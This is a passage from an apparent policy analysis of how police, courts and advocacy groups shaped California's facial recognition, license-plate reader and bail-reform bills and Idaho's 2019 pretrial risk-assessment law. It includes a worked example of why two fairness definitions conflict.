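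In *Divisions Grow Over Use of Facial Recognition in California*, a 2023 Sacramento Bee story carried by GovTech, Ting said the bill was probably his hardest in ten years and that he had to cut the time limit to three years. He remembered starting at ten years, but the first end date in the Senate gave the ban seven. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Police body cams shouldn't be surveillance tools* (2022), blamed the time limit entirely on pressure from police agencies.

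The evidence that police pressure led to the expiry date is good but incomplete. Police groups were on record against the bill before the Senate changed it, the change came just before a close vote, and the bill's author said he needed it. But no police group is on record asking for an expiry date, and the closest request was Lucien's, to leave room for better technology. Wavering senators may also have had doubts about permanently banning a fast-moving technology. Supporters of a ban can want a time limit too. In 2023 an Assembly committee that strongly favored a new body-camera ban cut its term from ten years to three so that the legislature could reconsider it as the software improved.

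### Two votes short

Because the ban was due to expire, supporters needed another bill passed in 2022 to keep it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked Ting to carry the renewal, but he declined because he didn't think he could pass it. Senator Steven Bradford, a Democrat from Gardena, took it up as Senate Bill 1038, which would have made the ban permanent. The *SB 1038 Fact Sheet* (2022) from ACLU California Action, the ACLU's state lobbying arm, lists that organization as the bill's sponsor and groups such as the Asian Law Alliance and the Black Alliance for Just Immigration as supporters. Police agencies lobbied against the bill.

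FastDemocracy's bill-tracking record *SB 1038* (2022) shows that the bill failed on May 26 despite a 19–9 vote in favor, because passage takes 21 of the Senate's 40 votes. Senators voted 38–0 the same day to allow a second attempt, so at least ten of them had not voted on the bill itself. In the California Senate, abstaining has the same effect as voting no and is easier to explain to both sides. Bradford moved the bill to the inactive file on May 27, and the ban expired on January 1, 2023.

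Opponents of the ban defeated its renewal in 2022 with fewer votes than they had when they lost in 2019. If the original law had had no expiry date, police groups would have needed 21 senators to repeal it, and only nine took their side on the renewal. The three-year limit helped them more than any argument they made in 2022, when committee staff had found no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered police work. As well as police pressure, a decision by Axon, the best-known maker of body cameras, worked against renewal. Axon had declined to put facial recognition in its cameras, which the ACLU presented as support for a ban, but a senator could as easily have taken it as a sign that a ban was not needed yet.

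### What police would accept in 2023

After the ban ended, Ting proposed rules for all police face searches instead. He told GovTech that he did not believe a full ban or moratorium could get through the legislature. As announced in March 2023, his Assembly Bill 642 was fairly light. It barred police from basing a warrant on a match alone and required agencies to use software evaluated by the federal agency NIST, adopt a written policy and publish annual reports. In the announcement from the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2023), the president of the police chiefs' association, Chris Catren, thanked Ting for "working collaboratively" on the bill. A police chief also testified for it.

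The bill then became much stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 642 (Ting)* (2023) describes the April 19 version. Police could use the software only for suspects in felony cases, missing or dead people, people in custody and emergencies. They could not use photo databases built in breach of a website's terms of service, which probably ruled out Clearview AI. Anyone police wrongly searched for could sue for at least $50,000 per violation. If the State Auditor found violations, the agency would have to stop using the software until it corrected them.

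Eighteen law enforcement bodies then withdrew their support. The only remaining supporters were the League of California Cities and one county supervisor, and the police chiefs' association was no longer listed. The committee's staff did not record why the police bodies left, but the timing suggests that the new conditions were the reason. None of the eighteen registered opposition, and they may have expected the bill to fail without it.

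More than 50 civil-rights groups opposed the stricter version, as they had opposed the lighter one. In a letter that the ACLU of Northern California (2023) posted, they argued that the bill claimed to set standards but in fact authorized the practice and would normalize mass surveillance. The committee passed it anyway, by 9 votes to 0, expecting further changes. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which rules on bills that cost money, often in batches and without giving reasons. That committee held the bill, and it formally died in February 2024. Its reports, audits and records would have been expensive, and the expense may have been enough to stop it.

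Democrat Lori Wilson's Assembly Bill 1034, which the ACLU sponsored, would have restored the body-camera ban. She wrote it partly because she thought the talks over Ting's bill centered too much on law enforcement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034 (Wilson)* (2023) lists 25 opponents, 23 of them police or sheriffs' organizations, from the statewide chiefs' and sheriffs' associations to police unions in towns such as Upland and Murrieta. The committee's staff quoted one letter as typical, from the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a federation of police unions. The letter described the bill and said the federation opposed it, but gave no reasons. AB 1034 passed the Assembly and a Senate committee, then went to the Senate's inactive file in September 2023. The next year legislators replaced its text with an unrelated measure.

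In a single spring, the same associations supported light rules on all face searches, withdrew their support when the rules became strict, and opposed a ban that covered only body cameras.

### AB 1814: a match alone is not enough

In 2024 Ting introduced another, much smaller bill. Assembly Bill 1814 would bar police from treating a facial recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause for an arrest or search, and bar judges from granting a warrant on a match alone. Officers would have to examine results with care and consider that a match might be wrong. The bill, which Ting called "a modest step", dropped AB 642's reports, accuracy tests and limits on databases.

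The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1814 (Ting)* (2024) lists the police chiefs' association, the League of California Cities and the Security Industry Association as supporters of the bill in April, and 14 groups, including the ACLU, as opponents. At this stage the committee added damages of up to $25,000 for anyone whom police arrested in breach of the bill's rule. The police chiefs' association continued to support the bill, and the Assembly then passed it by 70 votes to 0.

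Opposition grew in the Senate. By July, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1814 (Ting)* (2024) listed 66 opposing organizations, including Black Lives Matter California, faculty associations and abortion-rights groups. The five supporters were the police chiefs, the League of California Cities, the city of Visalia, a faculty association and a children's rights group. In mid-August the Senate Appropriations Committee let the bill die. This was surprising because the Judiciary Committee's analysis had marked the bill as having no fiscal effect, though a later amendment may have added a cost.

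| Bill | Main content | Police groups | Civil-liberties groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1215 (2019) | Ban on body-camera use | Against | For | Law until 2023 |
| SB 1038 (2022) | Permanent version of the same ban | Against | For | Two votes short in the Senate |
| AB 642 (March 2023) | Light rules for all searches | For | Against | Replaced by a stricter version |
| AB 642 (April 2023) | Strict rules and a right to sue | Withdrew support | Against | Held in Assembly Appropriations |
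| AB 1034 (2023) | New three-year body-camera ban | Against | For | No vote in the full Senate |
| AB 1814 (2024) | No arrest on a match alone | Chiefs for | Against | Died in Senate Appropriations |

An earlier bill, Assembly Bill 2261 by Democrat Ed Chau, also died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in 2020. It was evidently the first of three bills that the ACLU counted as attempts to approve government face searches.

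### Why police chiefs might want a weak rule

The chiefs' support for AB 1814 is easy to understand, since the rule would have restricted police very little. Senate Judiciary Committee staff thought the Constitution probably already required this, because a match alone is rarely probable cause. Police could still have run a facial recognition search on anyone for any reason. Oakland Privacy, a local group that opposed the bill, pointed out that it "only prevents outcomes", meaning arrests, physical searches and warrants. The group said Long Beach police had logged more than 700 facial recognition searches in 2020 with a protest as the stated reason, and AB 1814 would have allowed all of them.

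The bill's definitions might also have given police new search powers. They listed driver's licenses and databases "operated by third parties" among the photo collections police could search. The third-party category covers Clearview AI, which by then claimed to have more than 50 billion images. TechEquity Action, another opponent, argued that California police had no authority to search license photos in this way and that the bill would grant it. The bill included a clause meant to preserve other limits on such databases, but TechEquity Action thought the law cited there was irrelevant.

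A weak rule can also prevent a stronger one. Legislators who have voted for a safeguard have less reason to return to the subject, and a police department can answer a reporter's questions about face searches by citing a state law it obeys. No police group said this was its purpose, so it is an inference from the groups' interests.

The chiefs may also have wanted to prevent misuse. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1814 (Ting)* (2024) quotes a letter in which they wrote that there was a need to make sure departments did not misuse the technology. They wanted to use it for the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics, and one bad arrest in Los Angeles could have prevented that. A large department with careful detectives gains from a rule that restrains a careless one. The chiefs also kept supporting the bill after the committee added $25,000 in damages. A group that wanted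 only official approval for the technology might have dropped out at that point, as 18 police bodies had done the year before. However, the penalty was weak. Staff pointed out that an arrested person might never learn that police had used the software, and that a match plus a slight resemblance to a witness's description might be enough to satisfy the law.

### Why opponents preferred no rule

Civil-rights groups fought a bill that would have limited the police a little. According to *Once again, California refused to endorse face surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder, 2024), the ACLU's main reason was that the bill's safeguard had already failed elsewhere. By Cramer-Mowder's account, almost all the known wrongful arrests from face searches happened in places with exactly the same requirement.

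The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how the safeguard fails. In a 2023 letter to the Assembly committee, he described how software matched a blurry still from a shop's camera with his driver's license photo. The report included a warning that the match was only a lead. Detectives then showed a photo lineup that included Williams to a security consultant, who had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams, which gave the detectives a second piece of evidence, but it was not independent of the first. The software had chosen Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so anyone comparing his picture with the same video was likely to make the same mistake. Under AB 1814, the detectives could have argued that the match was not their sole basis for arresting him.

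The argument is strong for that case but weaker as a general claim, because known wrongful arrests are by definition the ones a rule did not stop. If a detective dropped a suspect because a match alone wasn't enough, nobody would have reported it. Police departments that use facial recognition often have a rule against relying on a match alone, so most wrongful arrests would occur under such a rule even if it prevented some.

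Opponents also argued that legal uncertainty slows the technology's adoption. Carlos Marquez, executive director of ACLU California Action, told The Sacramento Bee that the lack of "regulatory certainty" made vendors, cities and police hesitant to invest, and that a state law would end their hesitation. Police in Los Angeles do not seem to have hesitated much, since they ran nearly 30,000 searches from 2009 to 2020. A BuzzFeed News investigation in 2021 found that 140 state and local agencies in California had used or tried Clearview AI. Smaller departments may be more cautious, but evidence on them is thin. After Virginia permitted searches, none were reported, although the state attached many more conditions than AB 1814 did.

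Ting argued that doing nothing would also be harmful. California had almost no limits on police face searches, he had tried a ban and could not pass another, and AB 1814 left cities free to keep their own bans. He had also said that he would vote for Wilson's moratorium. He and the ACLU disagreed about what would follow a weak law. Ting called the bill a step, which implies that more would come. The ACLU expected it to settle the matter, with police able to cite the legislature's approval afterward. Research on lobbying gives the ACLU's fear some support, because defenders of existing law tend to win. But that finding should also have worried the ACLU about passing no law, because California's existing law barely limited the police, which suited them too.

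The ACLU credited the public with the bill's defeat. A coalition of more than 70 groups had campaigned against the bill before it failed. But nobody in the Assembly had opposed it, and the committee published no reasons, so it may have failed for a reason unknown outside the committee. The chiefs, who had supported the bill, kept the freedom they had before it.

### License-plate readers

California had already chosen to regulate license-plate readers, another police technology, rather than ban them. The cameras log plates, which police search to find stolen cars or trace suspects' movements. Vendors link the cameras into networks that departments share across the country. A 2015 state law, Senate Bill 34, required security and privacy measures and barred police from sharing the data with federal or out-of-state agencies.

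Many departments broke the 2015 law. *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that a state audit found violations in 2020. It also reports that since June 2024 the attorney general's office has contacted 18 agencies about possible or known breaches and sued the city of El Cajon. CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet, found that police and sheriffs in Southern California repeatedly gave license-plate data to immigration agencies. In 2023, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee cited departments' failure to follow the law as a reason to doubt that rules on facial recognition would protect anyone. That supports the ACLU's side of the argument about weak rules. But without the 2015 law the sharing would have been legal, and the auditor and attorney general would have had nothing to enforce.

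Legislators have tried and failed to tighten the rules every year since 2022. A 2023 bill by Democrat Josh Lowenthal would have required police to delete within 30 days any plate data that did not match a list of wanted vehicles. It was still in a Senate committee a year later. In 2025 the legislature passed a bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it would have made police delete plate data after 60 days.

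Senator Sabrina Cervantes, a Democrat from Riverside, tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 1013. It would have limited police to using license-plate data to find criminal suspects or missing people. It would also have required training, restricted sharing with national databases by default, and ordered the attorney general to carry out random audits. Nearly 40 law enforcement agencies and police unions opposed it. They objected mainly to the limit on how long the data could be stored, since old plate records had helped solve cold cases and find missing people.

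The sponsors conceded that point and amended the bill to require police to move data to an archive after 60 days instead of deleting it after 30. Officers would need a warrant to search the archive, except in an active investigation or a search for a vehicle. The sheriffs' association still opposed the bill.

The amended bill allowed the longer storage that police had asked for, but the governor had raised nearly the same objection as the police when he vetoed the 2025 bill. A sponsor who wanted his signature would have dropped the deletion rule even without letters from sheriffs. Police lobbying may have led to the veto, but the public record does not show whether it did.

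SB 1013 passed the Senate, but on the last day of the 2026 session the Assembly's majority leader, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, stopped it before a floor vote. CalMatters counted it among a handful of bills that had looked set to pass and "died under mysterious circumstances", though it thought the bill might have lost a vote anyway, given legislators' support for license-plate readers. Salzillo, who had argued against the ban on facial recognition in body cameras in 2019 and was now the sheriffs' legislative director, said his group was glad. Cervantes said she would continue the fight in 2027.

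Under Culpepper's theory, the great public attention to license-plate readers that August should have hurt the police groups. They still won, through a quiet step that spared Assembly members from voting for or against the cameras. Most of California's facial recognition bills ended similarly, either in a committee that gave no reasons or on an inactive list. The one exception, SB 1038, failed because senators abstained. Killing bills this way favors whoever is content with the existing law and leaves little evidence of who asked for what.

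### Canceled contracts

While the bill was failing in Sacramento, cities and police departments were giving up license-plate readers. More than 200 cities or law enforcement agencies nationwide ended contracts for them in August 2026, the most in any month since 2021, according to the advocacy group Secure Justice. Its leader, Brian Hofer, was once held at gunpoint by sheriff's deputies after a reader wrongly identified his car as stolen. In California, elected officials in El Cerrito and Campbell ended their cities' contracts with Flock Safety, a leading supplier, as did the police in Los Angeles and Redwood City.

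By then, several scandals and the fear that immigration agents would get the data had caused anger over license-plate readers. The Washington Post found more than 70 cases nationwide in which officers had used the readers to track wives, former partners or people they were pursuing romantically. A former Riverside County deputy went to prison in February for stalking his ex-fiancée with Flock's system. In July the Los Angeles police published an audit showing that one in three vehicles Flock's cameras flagged as stolen had been flagged by mistake. Supporters of the cameras could point to successes. CalMatters' *'Don't Flock me'* (2026) credited them with helping to catch suspected murderers, bank robbers and hit-and-run drivers in the previous year.

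El Cerrito and Campbell fit a pattern in which police groups win in the legislature and lose in city councils, but in Los Angeles and Redwood City the police ended the contracts themselves. A statewide association can oppose every limit on a tool while some of its members decide that the tool isn't worth the trouble, because a chief, unlike a lobbyist in Sacramento, has to answer to a mayor, a council and local reporters.

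Inaction by the legislature favors the police, because the cameras stay unless a bill passes. But a city has to keep paying for its camera subscription, so opponents can win by persuading it to stop paying. City councils also passed the 2019 bans on police facial recognition in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley. A small group can fill a council chamber more easily than it can sway 21 state senators.

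Surveillance may not fall in proportion to the number of canceled contracts. More than 230 police and sheriffs' departments in California still use plate readers, by Cervantes's count, and a city that drops Flock can buy from another company or ask a neighboring department for its data. Similarly, after San Francisco banned facial recognition, its police repeatedly asked departments in nearby towns to run suspects' photos, a Washington Post review found. A police spokesman admitted that the requests had violated the ordinance, and the city did not penalize the department.

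## Idaho: courts and the demand that risk scores be free of bias, 2019

In California, police chiefs backed light rules on face searches and withdrew their support when the terms became strict. Idaho's legislature had faced a similar choice between light and strict rules in 2019, over pretrial risk scores. Greg Chaney, a Republican state representative from Caldwell, introduced House Bill 118 to ban the scores until their users had shown them to be free of bias. Nineteen days later the House deleted that requirement, and the legislature later passed a law requiring openness instead. The users were judges, county pretrial staff and, in Ada County, which contains Boise, the sheriff's office. Most of the evidence about their part in the change comes from Chaney.

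### How a score adds up

In February 2019, the month Chaney introduced his bill, Ada County started using the Idaho Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, which it had adapted from a tool used in Virginia. According to *Predicting risk*, a report by the Boise television station KTVB, sheriff's staff interviewed most people booked into the jail and scored their answers to eight questions. The total score, from 0 to 14, put each person in one of six risk categories. The questions covered topics such as missed court dates, drug use and work, and Chaney worried that some of them built a "socioeconomic profile". He told Public News Service's *Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials* (2019) that such tools were just taking off in Idaho, but his own Canyon County had used Virginia's tool since 2009.

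The Public Safety Assessment, a rival tool developed by the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, has no questions about work or drugs. Bannock County (2022), in southeastern Idaho, announced that it would use the tool from January 2023. It turns nine facts into three scores, and its points are public, so anyone can do the sum by hand. These are the points for two of the scores:

| Fact about the defendant | Points toward missing court | Points toward a new arrest |
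|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 for any | 1 for a misdemeanor, 1 more for a felony |
| Earlier violent convictions | 0 | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Missed court date before that | 1 | 0 |
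| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 0 | 2 |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 |

Police arrest a hypothetical 30-year-old man while a theft charge against him is still open. He has one misdemeanor conviction with no jail time, and he missed three court dates last year. For the open charge, the conviction and the missed dates, he gets 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 points toward missing court and 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 toward a new arrest. The tool converts each total to a score from 1 to 6, giving him a 5 for missing court and a 4 for a new arrest. Bannock County uses the scores to recommend one of four release levels, from simple court reminders up to weekly visits to a pretrial officer.

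The open theft charge accounts for half of his new-arrest points. Without it he would have 3 points and a score of 3. Heavier policing of his neighborhood could therefore raise his score by one.

### Two meanings of "free of bias"

Chaney's bill responded to a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica. KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* reports that ProPublica examined about 7,000 people arrested in Florida and scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool. ProPublica found that COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones.

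The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) defined bias in a way that went further than ProPublica's complaint. A tool was free of bias if it predicted "successfully at the same rate" for people in protected classes as for others, and if its rate of error was also "balanced" between them. These two requirements can conflict.

Suppose a court scores 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 of the A's and 30 of the B's would miss court if released. The tool labels 75 of the A's high-risk, 45 of whom would miss court, and 25 of the B's, 15 of whom would. A high-risk label is therefore right 60 percent of the time in both groups, which looks fair, but the false-alarm rates differ. The tool wrongly labels 30 of the 50 A's who would come to court, or 60 percent, and 10 of the 70 B's who would, or 14 percent.

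A designer could bring group A's false-alarm rate down to 14 percent by relabeling 57 of its high-risk members as low-risk. The tool can't identify which of them would come to court, so most of the people relabeled would miss court. A low-risk label would then mean a 48 percent chance of missing court in group A and 20 percent in group B, and judges would be releasing people from both groups under the same label.

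The general rule is a short equation. Let *p* be the share of a group who would miss court, *v* the share of high-risk labels that are right, and *m* the share of no-shows whom the tool labels low-risk:

false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are equal for two groups and *p* is not, the false-alarm rates have to differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm or never catches anybody. A court might instead have read "successfully" to mean overall accuracy. A tool could then meet both conditions, but only if its false-alarm rate equaled its miss rate, with the same value in both groups, and few designers would aim for that.

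Idaho's small population made it harder to show that a tool was free of bias, because the bill covered every class that state or federal law protects. If a county scored 30 members of a minority who all came to court, and had wrongly flagged nine of them, the measured false-alarm rate would be 30 percent, but with so few people the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 14 to 46 percent. With enough data, researchers could run such tests. In Florida, *Validation of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument–Revised in Palm Beach County* (Copp, Blomberg and colleagues, 2019) examined predictive bias as well as accuracy. Certifying a tool for every protected class would be much harder.

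### From a ban to a disclosure law

Chaney himself moved the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which replaced the whole bill on February 27. The Senate amended the bill again in March, and the enacted text is the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019). Discovery, in the last row, is the process by which one side in a case gets evidence from the other.

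| Subject | As introduced | After the House amendment | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the tool is free of bias | Required before any use | Removed | Removed |
| Validation report | User must post it online | Removed | Removed |
| Records behind the tool | Open to the public | Open, along with policies on its use | Open, but limited to what the builder used, plus records and written policies on use and validation |
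| Defendant's own score | No specific right | Right to see all the calculations and data | Same |
| Trade secrets as a reason to refuse discovery | Barred in criminal cases | Barred in criminal and civil cases | Same, but only for the records in the third row |

Besides the bias test, the House removed the original bill's requirement that each user validate its tool and publish the report. The enacted law opens any existing validation records to the public but doesn't require anyone to create them, so a county could comply while using a tool that nobody had ever checked. The House version also barred builders and users from resisting discovery with trade-secret "or other protections". The Senate narrowed this slightly, to intellectual property protections, so builders and users could still object on grounds such as privacy.

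The bill's remaining provisions drew wide support. The ACLU of Idaho backed the bill as a check on racial bias, and the conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation rated it favorably because it opened government records, according to Haunschild (2019), *House Bill 118*. The Idaho Legislature's official history shows that the House passed it 66 to 2 on March 4, the Senate 33 to 0 on March 18, and the House again 60 to 0 a week later. Governor Brad Little signed it on March 28. It was the first state law specifically on openness in pretrial risk tools, according to a notice from the privacy group EPIC, *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019).

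### Chaney's account of the users

Chaney (2019) wrote in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, an article for the legal news service Law360, that the biggest pushback came once it emerged that nobody could show the tools were free of bias. He said users "basically admitted that they [the tools] were likely to be biased" and that the bill would therefore eliminate them. He did not want that, so he and his House colleagues settled for openness.

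Chaney had little reason to invent a defeat for his own proposal, and other reporting supports his account of the resistance. Kathy Griesmyer, policy director of the ACLU of Idaho, had testified for the bill and told a reporter later in 2019 that she hadn't expected it to be so controversial. She thought people had taken it as an attack on Ada County's tool. The county had only just started using the tool, which would explain why a ban felt aimed at it.

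The admission of bias is much more doubtful. Chaney did not name anyone who made it, and the users quoted in the press took the opposite view. Katie Martin, who managed Ada County's pretrial unit, told KTVB that the tool leveled the playing field because it moved bail decisions away from money. Melissa Moody, the district's administrative judge, said that judges kept all their discretion. Chaney's test was close to impossible for any tool to pass, so an official could honestly have told him that none would pass without thinking the county's tool was unfair. Chaney may have mistaken a complaint about the definition for an admission of bias.

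His position also shifted. In MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, published while the bill awaited the governor, he said he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones. In Law360 he said losing them would not have been a positive outcome, and that he hoped better research could produce fair ones. Both statements may have been sincere, but they leave it unclear how hard the users had to push.

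### The defense lawyers and the bail bond industry

By Chaney's account, the only opposition to the bill at its hearings came from the Idaho Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, even though a lawyer whose client scores badly gains a great deal from seeing the calculation. Chaney said the association had a deal with the state Supreme Court and the Idaho Criminal Justice Commission, a state advisory body, to propose a package of bail laws in 2020. The package would have spread risk scores across the state. Many reformers then saw scores as a way to get poor defendants out of jail without paying bail. Even the ACLU of Idaho's *SJR 104 Constitutional Amendment on Bail* (2018) had recommended risk-based assessments, a year before Griesmyer testified that the tools "cannot avoid racial bias".

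Chaney said the package would have ended the constitutional right to bail "in favor of exclusive use of algorithms". That is probably an overstatement, judging by the commission's 2018 proposal. The Spokesman-Review's *Constitutional amendment on pre-trial detention introduced* reported that the amendment would have let judges deny bail to people accused of "dangerous crimes", with the legislature deciding which crimes counted. But legislators could see that a larger change was possible, because California had passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk scores. According to Chaney, news of the Idaho deal made them more interested in his bill.

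The bail bond industry had reasons to want the original ban, since a company loses a customer when a judge releases a defendant on a low risk score. Jeff Clayton, head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group, praised the bill's bias requirement in JURIST's *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (2019). Idaho senators had raised the effect on bail bond businesses when they discussed the 2018 amendment. There is no sign that the industry asked Chaney for the bill, and Chaney's worries about race and secrecy match those of the civil rights groups he cited. If the industry did lobby for the ban, the tools' users defeated it on the clause that mattered most to both.

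### Why secrecy was cheap to give up

Chaney had expected the tools' owners to fight for their trade secrets, but John Arnold, speaking for Arnold Ventures, endorsed the proposal and said that risk tools were "too important to be black boxes". He added that private companies might leave the field once they could not protect their intellectual property, and that philanthropy should build open tools instead. Chaney commended his courage in taking a position that might hurt his own business. But Arnold Ventures is a philanthropic organization that doesn't depend on selling scores, and the rule would have hurt commercial developers more. Its support resembles Stigler's account of producers who accept rules that burden their rivals, though Arnold's remark about companies leaving reads more like a prediction than a goal.

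Ada and Canyon Counties used versions of a tool that came from another state's government, so they had no vendor's secret to protect. But they valued the tool, and the ban would have taken it away. The Ada County Sheriff's Office had been working with the MacArthur Foundation, a large charity, since 2015 to reduce its jail population, and its staff had completed about 5,700 assessments by November 2019. The office said that 91 percent of the people released had committed no new crime before their cases ended. That figure is weak evidence for the tool, because most defendants stay out of trouble anyway, and a score should be judged by whether people with high scores get into trouble more often. Jail costs gave counties another motive to oppose the ban. Bannock County estimated that holding one person cost about $85 a day, and used 200 to 300 people in its calculation.

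Agencies sometimes resist disclosure when the records could embarrass them. In Colorado, the television station 9NEWS used risk assessment records to show errors in how the state screened parolees. A bill to keep such records open became law in June 2026 (Roberts, 2026, *Colorado House bill aims to make sure parolee risk assessment records are...*), but only after the Senate narrowed it to cover just the total score and the resulting level of supervision. In Idaho in 2019, nobody had yet used the records to find mistakes.

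Legislators most likely dropped the bias test because users objected, since the sponsor who wanted the test gave that reason himself. It is harder to judge how much the objections mattered, because the test was so badly suited to any real tool that a statistician's advice alone might have persuaded legislators to drop it.

### After the law

The system that Chaney feared had not arrived by the end of 2022. Counties were still picking their own tools, and Bannock County's pretrial director complained that low-risk defendants were sitting in jail on bonds they couldn't afford. Parts of the courts' wider program did pass. In a 2018 paper, the Idaho Supreme Court had announced plans for a law to authorize and fund county pretrial supervision, which 30 counties already provided. The Idaho Legislature passed a bill on supervision and its fees in the 2019 session with no votes against. In February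 2020 the association of Idaho counties was promoting a bill on fees for the pretrial release of juveniles, according to Westbrook's *Update on Priority Legislation* (2020).

The courts later set a statewide standard without the legislature. In November 2024 the Idaho Supreme Court ordered that, from January 2025, judges could consider only risk assessment tools it had approved (*In Re: Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools*, 2024). It approved Virginia's tool and the Public Safety Assessment. Courts may keep using them only if they are validated locally by the start of 2030 and every five years after that. Like Chaney's original bill, the order makes approval a condition of use. But the approval comes from the Supreme Court, which heads the court system that uses the scores, and the order does not mention bias.

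The order also adds to the records that must be disclosed under the 2019 law, which covers records of a local validation. The law was still in the state code in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910*. During the 2019 hearings, Michael Ekstrand, a professor at Boise State University, told the House committee that he would like to study the tools for bias if he could get the data. The five-year studies should give researchers like him local figures, if they ask for them.

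## California: courts, probation officers and the vote on bail algorithms, 2018–2020

Idaho's judges and sheriffs kept their risk scores in 2019 because legislators dropped a test for bias. In 2018, California's judges and probation chiefs had won a much larger victory with Senate Bill 10, which would have abolished money bail and put risk scores at the center of pretrial release in every county. Bail bond companies, which the law would have put out of business, forced a statewide vote on it. Voters rejected it as Proposition 25 in November 2020, so it never took effect.

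### Scores in place of bail

Under money bail, a defendant gets out of jail by depositing a sum that the court returns if he shows up for trial. People who can't raise the sum can pay a bail agent a nonrefundable fee, usually 10 percent of the bail. California's median bail was $50,000, so the typical fee was about $5,000, and people who couldn't pay it waited in jail.

SB 10 would have ended money bail on October 1, 2019. The lawyer Thomas Hiltachk's *Request for Title and Summary for Proposed Referendum* (2018) includes the bill's full text. Each county's court would have set up an office called Pretrial Assessment Services. Most people arrested for misdemeanors would have gone home within 12 hours without a score. The office would have scored everybody else, using facts such as past convictions and missed court dates, and rated them low, medium or high risk. It would have released low-risk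 people, normally within a day and without asking a judge. For medium-risk people, it would have followed a rule written by the local court. High-risk people would have stayed in jail until arraignment, the first court hearing.

At arraignment the judge had to release the defendant unless the prosecutor asked for detention. If the prosecutor did, a hearing would follow within three court days, and the judge could hold the defendant only on "clear and convincing evidence" that no condition of release would protect the public or bring him back to court. The law presumed this for some defendants, including people accused of violent felonies. A high score also triggered the presumption, but only alongside another fact, such as a serious conviction in the past five years or being on probation when arrested.

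The score would often have made no difference, because the act listed a dozen other grounds that barred the office from releasing someone, including an earlier charge still awaiting trial. The man with the open theft charge in the Idaho example would have stayed in jail until a judge reviewed his case, even with a low score.

The courts would have controlled almost every part of the system. The chief justice chairs the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. The council would have kept a list of approved tools, and each county's court would have had to choose from it. Seven people picked by the chief justice, three of them judicial officers, would have set the cutoffs for low, medium and high risk scores, which would have determined how many people stayed in jail.

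### What the judges asked for

Senator Bob Hertzberg, a Democrat from Van Nuys, introduced the bill in December 2016. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Bail* (2017) names nine sponsoring organizations, including the ACLU, the state's public defenders, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and Silicon Valley De-Bug, a civil-rights group from San Jose. Police unions and bail agents opposed the bill. That early version already relied on risk scores but barred judges from considering them at a contested detention hearing. It also required counties to publish each tool's factors and weights, and the studies behind it.

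In June 2017 the council's lobbyist sent the Assembly a six-page letter of concern, the first document in the Judicial Council of California's *Senate Bill 10 (Hertzberg), as amended March 27, 2017* (2017). It is an unusually good piece of evidence, because it lists specific objections more than a year before the text changed. These are the ones that can be checked against the enacted law:

| The council's objection in June 2017 | The law as enacted in August 2018 |
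|---|---|
| Judges could detain only people charged with a violent or serious crime | Prosecutors could seek detention whatever the charge |
| Nearly everyone arrested for a misdemeanor would go free before a judge saw the case | Exceptions for domestic violence, stalking and several other grounds |
| Detailed instructions to judges belonged in court rules, not statutes | The council would write the rules on scores, release and detention |
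| The bill dictated a tool's contents, and only the Arnold foundation's tool seemed to qualify | Courts would choose from the council's own list |
| Judges had to justify departing from the pretrial agency's advice, and courts had to report how often they agreed | Judges had to give the advice "significant weight" and explain a detention, with no report on agreement |
| High-risk defendants could still buy their release | No money bail |
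| Courts needed at least two years to prepare | About 13 months |

The council got what it wanted in every row of the table but the last. On August 16, 2018, the day Hertzberg made the new text public, the council's administrative director wrote to him in support, saying the bill now met the recommendations of a working group that Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye had set up in 2016. KPBS's *Breakthrough In Effort To End Cash Bail In California* called the details "closely guarded" until that day, so the judges had evidently seen the text before the public did.

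People on both sides gave the same account of the rewrite. Anne Irwin, whose group Smart Justice California had moved from support to neutrality, told The Appeal in *California could soon end money bail, but at what cost?* that the council and the chief justice "got the pretrial structure that they wanted". Governor Jerry Brown had made his support conditional on theirs, which gave the judges something close to a veto. Hertzberg defended the changes in San Jose Inside's *California Ends Money Bail*, saying that the bill as first written "did not have the votes".

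The bill included risk scores from the beginning, although a CalMatters commentary said they were inserted at the judges' request. The judges changed how the scores could be used. Under the bill in 2017, a score could affect the conditions of a person's release, and by August 2018 it could help keep that person in jail.

### Probation's clause

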